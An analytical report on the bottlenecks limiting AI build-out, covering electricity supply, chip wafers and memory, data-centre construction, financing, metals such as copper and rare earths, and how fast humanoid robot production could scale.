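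Solar power with batteries avoids the wait for gas turbines. A solar farm in Texas averages about 20% of its rated output over a year, so a steady gigawatt takes about 5 GW of panels. Eighteen hours of storage, or 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries, would cover most nights. If installed panels cost $1 a watt and batteries $200 per kilowatt-hour, the panels would cost $5 billion and the batteries $3.6 billion, together less than a third of the cost of the data centre and its chips. A long cloudy spell would still drain the batteries, so the operator would need some gas generators or have to stop work.

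Land is another limit, because the solar data centres Handmer has in mind would each cover 50,000 acres, about 200 square kilometres. He thinks the United States could build a complete solar supply chain in two years or less by telling manufacturers to copy their existing factories at any cost. Patel points out that many of Handmer's predictions assume wartime levels of effort. Handmer argues more persuasively that buyers are less likely to face a five-year queue for solar panels because dozens of companies make them.

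Nuclear plants produce steady power without burning fuel, but new ones will supply little before the 2030s. The industry has to rebuild supply chains that shrank when orders stopped. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* warns that even complete deregulation would leave large engineering and financial risks. Restarting a closed reactor should be quicker than building one, because most of the plant is already there, but few closed reactors are still intact enough to restart.

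### Using less at peak hours

Engineers build a grid for its busiest few hours of the year. For half of 2024, 42% of the capacity on ERCOT's grid was idle. A data centre that cut its demand in the busiest hours could use that idle capacity the rest of the time without requiring a new power plant.

Ostrovsky reports an estimate that American grids could find room for 76 GW of data centres if the data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. That equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown, though operators would more likely make partial cuts over more hours. The cost looks very low. If a gigawatt's worth of chips costs $20 billion and lasts five years, leaving the chips idle for 22 hours wastes about $10 million.

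Ostrovsky says that if data centres could easily cut their power use when demand peaks, they would already be doing it. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* points out that training is the most flexible work, because it can stop and resume from a saved checkpoint. Users expect prompt answers, so to cut power on a hot afternoon the company would have to serve them from another region. The 76 GW also depends on where the data centres are, since spare power stations elsewhere don't help a site whose local lines are full.

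Regulators have begun to offer faster connections in return for flexibility. ERCOT's Batch Zero rules include optional routes for large users who bring their own generation or let the operator control their demand. Texas already lets power plants connect before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to switch off when lines are full. Works in Progress attributes much of the speed of ERCOT's queue to this rule. Elsewhere, most power plant owners decline such offers because they would lose the payments for guaranteeing supply at peak times.

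### The United States and China

Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, who follows Chinese technology, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there considered electricity a "solved problem". By official figures, China added roughly 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States about 50 GW.

The gap between China and the United States is harder to measure in usable energy than in capacity. More than four-fifths of China's additions were wind and solar, which produce well below their rated output, and China's total includes rooftop panels that the American figure leaves out. Still, if the new Chinese capacity averages only a fifth of its rating, one year's additions would produce about 86 GW, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

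America has added generating capacity more slowly partly because its electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, so it needed few new power plants. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, it built for growth of 5% a year or more. The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates that AI will require 75 to 100 GW of new American generation by 2030. That equals two years of additions at the 2024 rate, but most of the 2024 additions were solar farms and batteries, which need a great deal of extra capacity to supply steady power.

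China can also expand supply faster because it makes more of the equipment. Patel puts its yearly solar manufacturing at 20 times America's. But China has much less access to advanced chips because the United States restricts them, and Handmer said in 2025 that China could barely make its own. For now, the lack of chips limits how much of its surplus electricity China can use for AI.

### Whether power really binds

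Many people in the industry think electricity supply will determine how fast AI grows. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and calls supplying it a significant challenge. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes a severe near-term supply shortage. According to Hyperdimensional, the shortages of transmission lines, transformers and turbines probably won't fully ease in the next few years. AI companies have a reason to stress the problem, since they would benefit from faster permits and public money for the grid, but the lead times reported by the IEA and Berkeley Lab don't rely on the companies' claims.

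In December 2025, an Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho and colleagues, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, argues that because energy costs little compared with hardware, a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to power them.

For a one-gigawatt data centre, $20 billion of chips spread over five years cost $4 billion a year, and a $10 billion building that lasts 15 years adds about $0.7 billion. Electricity costs another $0.7 billion a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, half the average American household rate. That is about 13% of the total, close to the 10% that Handmer gives for electricity's share of the cost of serving an AI model's users. Paying double for power would add $0.7 billion a year, while leaving the chips idle for a year would waste $4 billion.

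Handmer goes further and argues that AI companies could pay 100 times as much for power while raising a $100 subscription only to $110. His example works only if serving that customer costs about $1 before the increase, including 10 cents for electricity. For a company whose costs are close to its prices, the same rise in power prices would multiply the cost of serving a customer about elevenfold if electricity were also a tenth of that cost.

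The argument from cost has a more serious problem. Any one company can outbid the others for a turbine, but if they all bid more, the price rises and the number of turbines stays the same. Higher prices increase the total power available only as fast as manufacturers build new factories or buyers switch to alternatives that are easier to get, such as small engines, solar panels and flexible connections. The argument is therefore stronger for a single developer than for the whole industry, and stronger for 2030 than for 2027.

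Money also can't buy public consent, and spending it may make consent harder to get. PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion at its 2025 auction for future capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. According to an independent monitor cited by Ostrovsky, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and data centres caused up to a quarter of the increase. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that in some regions, forecasts of AI demand can raise household bills before anyone builds a data centre, because utilities pay generators in advance to reserve capacity. New York began a year-long halt on data centre projects in July 2026, a month before the Texas pause, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

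The most prominent project of 2026 fits Epoch AI's view. Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the eight buildings at Abilene had been delivered. Epoch AI converts this to 618 MW and estimates that the last two buildings opened around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Kern finds that the Texas projects now under construction tend to have a customer and their own power supply. Kern cites a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. It seems that rich developers can still get a large site running during a shortage.

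Finished projects are a biased sample because they all secured power. Projects that couldn't are harder to identify. Some may be among the stalled approvals in Texas, though nobody can yet tell which of the 474 GW would have been built without the pause. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* notes that only a small fraction of the proposed load has been switched on.

The evidence so far suggests that scarce power delays projects and pushes them towards gas, but its effect on how much capacity is built overall is less certain. Chips are also in short supply, and if they are scarcer than energy equipment, more electricity would do little to speed up the build-out. Handmer said in 2025 that xAI was concentrating on chips because it understood that they were the key bottleneck.

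## Making the chips and building the data centres

A developer who has secured power still needs chips and a building to put them in. In 2026 the chips seem to have been harder to get. The Washington think tank CNAS expected chip production to limit the growth of AI computing until at least spring 2027 (*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, 2026).

### How an accelerator is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI accelerators, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC builds each circuit in layers. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, other machines etch the pattern or deposit new material, and the cycle repeats. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know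 about AI chips* (2026). TSMC then cuts the finished wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations.

High-bandwidth memory comes from other fabs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. TSMC mounts the stacks beside the logic dies on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. The industry calls this method CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

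New chip factories take several years to build, but once they exist, production takes months. Epoch AI assumes a lag of about 12 weeks for logic and eight weeks for memory and packaging before a chip is ready for sale.

Memory made up 63% of the four designers' spending on components by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts their total spending on components at $52 billion in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024.

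### Wafers

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest accelerators from Nvidia and Google, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run at close to 100%, sometimes above, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. CNAS reports that customers have booked the newer 2-nanometre lines through 2028. They have also reserved all the output of a fourth fab in Arizona that TSMC had not yet begun to build.

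This shortage exists even though AI uses a small share of advanced wafers. The four designers bought only about 12% of them in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and network equipment. For years AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those industries, but this becomes harder as AI's share grows. The total computing power of AI chips sold has risen about 2.5-fold a year and the performance of each chip about 1.6-fold, so the number of chips sold has risen about 1.6-fold a year. If wafer use grew at that rate and TSMC added no capacity, AI's share would reach half in 2028. AI would probably reach that share sooner on the 3-nanometre lines, where its demand is concentrated.

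A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. CNAS attributes much of the delay to clean rooms, which must have purer air than an operating theatre because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. Fabs also depend on practical know-how that nobody has written down. TSMC is now trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Those that make advanced chips will need EUV machines from ASML, which will have to expand too.

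TSMC told investors on 15 October 2026 that it expects to double its 2-nanometre output in 2027 (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Yicai, 2026). A second Arizona fab should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and a new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). The company kept its 2026 capital budget at $60–64 billion (*TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

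TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has become less confident about when the shortage will end. In April he expected supply to meet demand in 2027. In October, according to 郑, he said the gap was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. Some of those orders may be inflated. During the pandemic chip shortage, customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers, and manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle factories.

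### Memory

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects memory to stay scarce for longer than that. In August 2026 he predicted that the shortage would last through the end of 2030 and that supply and demand would then become more balanced, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. The company repeated the forecast in October. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that it had long-term contracts by then for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

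SK Hynix stands to gain from this forecast, since customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts at high prices. Its quarterly revenue reached a record $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). But its customers act as if they believe the forecast. Some have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines inside them, according to Epoch AI. The forecast is firmer for 2028 than for 2030, because most fabs that could add memory in 2028 must already be under construction, while supply in 2030 depends partly on plants that nobody has started building.

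High-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, so each expansion of its production greatly reduces the memory available for other products. Newer accelerators also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, and some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. CNAS cites forecasts that higher memory prices would shrink the smartphone market by 13% and the PC market by 11% in 2026.

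American designers also gained supply that used to go to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed that market. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all the world's output. They can't repeat that gain, so further growth in supply must come from new fabs or from memory that would otherwise go into phones and computers.

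### Putting up the buildings

Contractors clear the land and put up the shell of a data centre, then install the power equipment, cooling, servers and network. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, assumes that installation takes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, unless the images show that cooling or power equipment is late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power at one to 3.6 years.

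The fastest builders have started with existing buildings. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days inside a former Electrolux factory, as the investment firm BOND notes. The company, now called SpaceXAI, bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025. Six months later, 200 MW was running, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site reached 946 MW by August 2026, with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because permits were quicker there.

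Epoch AI's November 2026 figures put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, about 20 months after the purchase. IT power is the capacity for the computing equipment alone, excluding cooling. The last column of the table is IT power divided by the site's computing capacity.

| Site | Owner | IT power | Computing, in H100 equivalents | Watts per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 840 |
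| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 880 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 |

Only weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first. The order of the top two remains uncertain, because Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but does less computing, because Amazon fills its data centres with its own Trainium chips.

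Ordinary construction is slower than the Memphis record. *Where Are All the Data Centers*, from the sceptical newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reported that two buildings of about 103 MW each were ready at Abilene nearly two years into the work, and that nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI's estimates now include two data centres of that size, and its figure of 824 MW for Abilene counts all eight buildings. But the campus probably took somewhat longer than the two years Epoch gives for a site of its size.

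The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Another 19 months at that pace would bring it to about 4,600 MW in mid-2028. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach only 2,263 MW by then. Unless a company starts a much larger site very soon and builds it as fast as the one in Memphis, the doubling time will lengthen to around 20 months. Plans can also shrink. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene and that Lordstown, which has another Stargate site, banned future data centres.

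Overall growth need not slow if the size of the largest data centre rises more slowly, because companies can build more sites of the same size. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power. With cooling and other overhead, they need 20.4 GW, or 1.3 times as much.

### How many gigawatts the chips can fill

Chip production sets a limit on how much new data-centre capacity companies can use each year:

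gigawatts a year = chips a year × watts per chip × overhead

Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A modern accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.5 to account for everything else that uses power. The chips shipped that quarter therefore need about 2 GW (800,000 × 1,000 watts × 2.5).

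The whole industry's stock of chips, measured in H100 equivalents, tripled during 2025 to 20.2 million, so that year's sales came to about 13.5 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 34 million in 2026. If each H100 equivalent needs 850 watts, about as much as at Colossus 2, the computing equipment sold that year would draw 29 GW. Including overhead, the data centres would need 1.3 times as much, or 38 GW.

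This figure may be a little high, because leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and many of those sold in 2026 are newer than the ones in Memphis. The IEA cites a limit of 25 GW of servers a year, based on memory production, or about 33 GW with the same overhead. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the chips made in 2026 can fill 30 to 40 GW of data centres.

That much power may be hard to connect. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States. At that share, the country would need to connect 22 to 29 GW a year, around half of the generating capacity it added in 2024, which data centres have to share with every other user. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, found that companies had announced more than 30 GW of data centres for 2026 but that only around 10 GW was likely to open that year.

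Those figures suggest that manufacturers are making chips faster than developers can plug them in, which is the opposite of what CNAS found. But SynMax's count may miss some sites, and operators can also put new chips into existing buildings, in spare space or in place of old chips. If many accelerators were sitting unused, their buyers should also be cutting orders, but Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity in 2026, and TSMC refused. Chips and power are probably similarly limiting, with chips somewhat more so for the largest buyers.

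### Paying for it

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, raised their spending plans again in July.

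Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion when it reached 946 MW, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, $725 billion would buy about 19 GW. The four companies will get less than that in 2026 because some of the money goes to other parts of their businesses and some, as the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, pays for capacity in later years.

Spending has grown by 75% or more in each of the past two years. At 75% a year, it would rise from $725 billion to about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.2 trillion in 2028, around 7% of today's American economy. So far these companies have paid mostly from the cash their businesses generate. But in June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow starting in the third quarter of 2026.

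As an illustration, if the four companies' cash flow just covers their spending in 2026 and then grows by 25% a year, they would fall short by $360 billion in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028. Companies this profitable could probably borrow the $360 billion, but covering the $1.1 trillion would require either a very large share of the world's credit or much more income from AI.

According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, renting a gigawatt of computing costs $10–13 billion a year. If the chips sold in 2026 use 30 to 40 GW, their users must eventually pay $300–520 billion a year, and the next year's chips will add to that. AI revenue is still smaller but is growing very fast. CNAS gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $30 billion in April 2026, up from $9 billion four months earlier, and Reuters, citing a source, puts it above $65 billion by the end of July.

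In an August 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Campbell Hutcheson used Anthropic's build-out to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. That seems right for 2027, but growth of 75% a year looks hard to finance beyond 2028 unless revenue keeps multiplying. A bad year for AI sales could stop that growth earlier, since lenders would see the shortfall before the new fabs opened.

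### Why the tightest constraint keeps moving

CNAS dates the first serious shortage of the boom to 2023, when TSMC could not package enough accelerators. Power for data centres became the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chips took its place in 2026. Epoch AI's data on components, which begin in 2024, show that packaging was still in very short supply until early 2025. Memory was then the scarcest component for the rest of that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and that "right now, again, it's chips."

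Differences in construction time explain much of this pattern. When demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, everything ran short, but TSMC could expand packaging fairly quickly. A data centre takes around two years to build and a fab up to four, so the fab shortage was likely to last longest. Manufacturers made that shortage worse by investing less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which meant they did not start fabs that are needed in 2026. Memory makers were losing money at the time, and past slumps had reduced their industry from more than 20 significant producers to three.

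Expecting a shortage in one part of the supply chain can also cause a shortage in another. A company that doubts it can get enough power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build fabs. There may then be too few chips when the power becomes available. Companies also face different limits. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had shifted from power to chips.

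TSMC's refusal of new orders and the jump in memory prices are better evidence than high computing rents that chips were a tighter limit in 2026 than powered buildings to run them in. An H100, a chip from 2022, now costs more to rent than it did several years ago, even though newer chips do the same work more cheaply, but a shortage of either chips or powered buildings would have that effect.

Packaging could also become the limit again. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million, reportedly because TSMC could not package enough. Wafers should become easier to get as new TSMC fabs open in 2027 and 2028, unless demand keeps growing faster than supply. SK Hynix expects memory to stay short until the end of 2030, which would limit the usefulness of the extra wafers. Power could become the main constraint again before then if other states follow Texas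 and New York in halting projects.

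## Mines, metals and robots

Power plants, chips and data centres are made of metal, so a metal shortage could slow all three. Robots need metal too, along with precision gears and factories that hardly exist yet.

### The metal in a gigawatt

Copper is the best documented metal in data centres. An AI training centre contains about 39 tonnes of it per megawatt, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026). Chinese centres use 47 tonnes per megawatt because their operators install more backup equipment.

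The power supply needs copper as well. S&P Global forecasts that the power lines and renewable plants serving data centres will take 1 million tonnes in 2040, when it expects 36 GW of new data centres. That is 28,000 tonnes per gigawatt, which brings the total to 67,000 tonnes per gigawatt. At the December 2025 price of $11,500 a tonne, the copper for one gigawatt costs about $770 million, compared with around $30 billion for the building and chips. AI companies could therefore outbid most other buyers.

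The world used 28 million tonnes of copper in 2025. If the chips made in a year fill 30 to 40 GW of data centres, those data centres and their power supply will need 2 to 2.7 million tonnes, or 7% to 10% of that total. Other forecasts are lower: S&P Global expects 1.8 million tonnes in 2030, and Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, cites an IEA estimate of just over half a million. S&P Global counts backup equipment and a share of the grid, which probably explains part of the difference between the two. Mining companies, which gain from talk of scarcity, were among the sponsors of S&P Global's study. *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, a column on a mining news site, points out that many announced data centres are late and that optical fibre is replacing some copper cable.

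Comparable figures for aluminium, steel and rare earths are hard to find. Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre metals demand* places most of the growth in aluminium and copper demand outside the data centre, in the wider power system. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one carrying the same current but weighs half as much. Replacing all 28,000 tonnes of copper in the power supply would therefore take 14,000 tonnes of aluminium. Smelting that much, at 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, would use about as much electricity as the data centre does in nine days. S&P Global sees little scope for the switch inside the building, because thick cables block airflow between densely packed servers.

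A generous guess for steel is a million tonnes per gigawatt, which assumes that a tenth of the $10 billion building cost goes on steel at $1,000 a tonne. Even at that rate, building 40 GW a year would take only about 3% of the iron the world mines. Rare earths go mainly into magnets for motors and wind turbines, so they matter more for robots than for servers. Data centres may put more strain on the supply of gallium, a minor metal. Van de Graaf reports that they could account for more than a tenth of world demand by 2030.

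### Ore, mines and refineries

Geologists call ore a reserve if companies can mine it profitably today, and a resource if they might do so one day. Copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, enough for 43 years at the present rate of mining, and estimates of total resources reach 5 to 6 billion tonnes. That is plenty of ore, but there may be too few mines to extract it as fast as it is needed.

A new copper mine takes an average of 17 years from discovery to first production. In S&P Global's data on 214 mines, exploration, studies, permits and lawsuits take 12.2 years, the decision to build takes another 2.6, and construction takes 2.3. The average has risen from 13 years for mines that opened in the late 2000s to 18 for those that opened in the early 2020s.

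Cheap AI labour might speed up the exploration and engineering studies. Governments would have to shorten permitting and consultations with local people, because these depend on the law. But companies have already found many deposits they have yet to mine, and a high enough price would make more of them worth developing. At the average 2025 price of $9,500 a tonne, only about 60% of planned new capacity would earn an adequate return.

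S&P Global expects copper demand to reach 42 million tonnes by 2040 and warns that supply could fall 10 million tonnes short. Data centres account for only a tenth of the growth in demand. However, the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) finds that new projects have narrowed the expected gaps for copper and lithium over the next ten years.

Refining capacity can fall short even when mines produce enough ore, and a few countries do most of the refining. According to the IEA, the top three refining nations held an average of 86% of the market for copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths in 2024, up from about 82% in 2020. Electric Energy Online (2026) reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the agency tracks, with an average share of around 70%.

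A rare-earth mine outside China does little to reduce this dependence if its ore still goes to China for refining. When China restricted rare-earth exports in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut or pause production. New refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia lowered China's share of rare-earth refining from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. But the refineries planned outside China could process only about two-thirds of the ore that mines outside China are expected to produce by 2035, and the planned magnet factories would make only a third of the magnets. Few companies outside China make the processing equipment, so money alone would not end the dependence quickly.

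### What poorer ore would cost

As miners use up the best deposits, they must dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder tested how much this would slow an automated economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In his model, which the next section explains, the economy reinvests all its output and grows at a continuous 0.788 a year, doubling in about ten and a half months. He multiplied the equipment and buildings that mining needs per unit of output, then recalculated the growth rate:

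| Sector with higher capital needs | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All mining, oil and gas | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

Binder based his realistic multipliers on the quality of the remaining ore. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy twice the size would need roughly as much again. Miners would then have to work ore containing 0.37% copper, which multiplies capital needs by about 1.4 (0.5 / 0.37). The multiplier would be 2 for an economy five times today's size and 3.3 for one ten times the size.

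For the first several doublings, Binder multiplies the capital needed for mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc by 2 to 3, and for iron and other ores by about 1.5. With these multipliers, mineral mining as a whole lowers the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about eight days. Doubling the capital needed for the first four metals alone lowers the growth rate by only 0.002. He considers even 0.02 too high, since manufacturers could switch to cheaper materials. Depletion of oil and gas would slow growth far more.

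Binder relied heavily on AI to write the appendices with his metal-by-metal estimates, and he calls these appendices less polished than the main text. An error in the estimates would matter little, because even a 20-fold increase for the copper group leaves growth at 0.751.

The test measures the cost of mining but leaves out the years spent on exploration and permits, so it is little help in estimating how soon the extra mines could open. It also assumes that costs rise smoothly. But in 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that below a certain grade, thought to be about 0.1% for copper, scarce metals sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times today's size would be mining copper ore of 0.15%, close to that grade, and would have good reason to replace copper with aluminium.

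### Metals for a much larger power supply

Binder also calculated the materials needed to build a worldwide solar power system from very light panels, a design described in a later section. The last column below shows reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Material | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
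| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the layer that absorbs sunlight, run short first, at three to four times the world's present energy use. Neither shortage seems likely to stop construction. Binder thinks a version of the layer without caesium should be possible. Brines and other deposits hold far more iodine than current reserves, and seawater could supply it at a higher cost.

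Copper lasts to such a large scale because the design uses only about 880 tonnes per gigawatt. S&P Global's forecast implies 28,000 tonnes per gigawatt for data centres' power supply. At that rate, copper reserves would run out at about 35 TW, without counting the wiring in the data centres themselves. The table also covers building the system only once, but the panels last just a year, so their owners would have to recycle nearly all the scarce materials.

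### What humanoid robots do today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from another, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of another Chinese industry body, who put the country's shipments above 40,000. The sources may define humanoids differently. Even the lowest count for those six months exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025.

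The average price of a humanoid robot has also fallen, from $37,000 to $29,600, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). That is already about the $30,000 Binder assumed, but his figure was for a machine that could do a manual worker's whole job.

The founder of LinkerBot, which makes robotic hands, estimated that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoid robots installed in 2025 did real work, according to Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China*. Most of the others were for entertainment.

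The robots already at work mostly move and sort objects in controlled surroundings. Eight AgiBot machines loaded and sorted devices at a tablet factory around the clock for six days. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a logistics site, and that Figure 02 worked 1,250 hours at BMW over about ten months, compared with about 1,700 for a full-time employee. UBTech's Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human on selected tasks. If it could keep that up day and night, it would replace one or two people on those tasks, whereas Binder assumes it would replace four. Robots' clumsiness matters most for an AI that has to do its own repairs, and researchers disagree about how soon better software will overcome it.

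### From thousands of robots to millions

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that demand for them becomes almost unlimited. They assume people still run the factories. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

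Part of the evidence comes from past surges in demand. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before wartime mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar boost would give robot arms, drones and wheeled robots doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Humanoid robots start from a much smaller base and could grow faster for a while.

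The tightest limit on parts is the supply of precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if none went to other uses. Reducer factories don't need clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are already plentiful. Copper isn't a serious limit either. At S&P Global's figure of 4 to 8 kilograms per robot, 100 million robots a year would use at most 3% of present supply.

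If factories start at 10,000 robots a year and aim for 100 million, output must double about 13.3 times. That would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or 11 to 18 years at 10 to 16 months per doubling. At one doubling a year, factories would have built about 140 million robots in total by the end, half of them in the final year. This is still fewer than the 230 million needed, by Binder's estimate, to replace a billion manual workers.

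The industry has already completed some of those doublings. Morgan Stanley forecasts shipments of 50,000 Chinese humanoids in 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*), which would leave 11 doublings to reach 100 million a year. If output reached 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled yearly, it would pass 100 million in 2034 or 2035.

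### Converting car factories

Converting car factories to make humanoid robots could save several years because they already have large buildings, trained workers and assembly equipment. Many humanoid parts also overlap with those of electric vehicles, according to McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*. In the United States, a full refit takes 6 to 10 months, while a new factory takes two years or more. China gains less from conversion because it can build a new plant in 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint.

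A car plant makes about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year. Denain and Rivière estimate 0.09 humanoids per square foot for Agility's robot factory, but that figure is based on a production target far above the factory's current output. The world builds roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so a tenth of its car factories might have room to make 8 million humanoids a year. Converting them would replace more than nine of the 13.3 doublings, starting from 10,000 humanoids a year.

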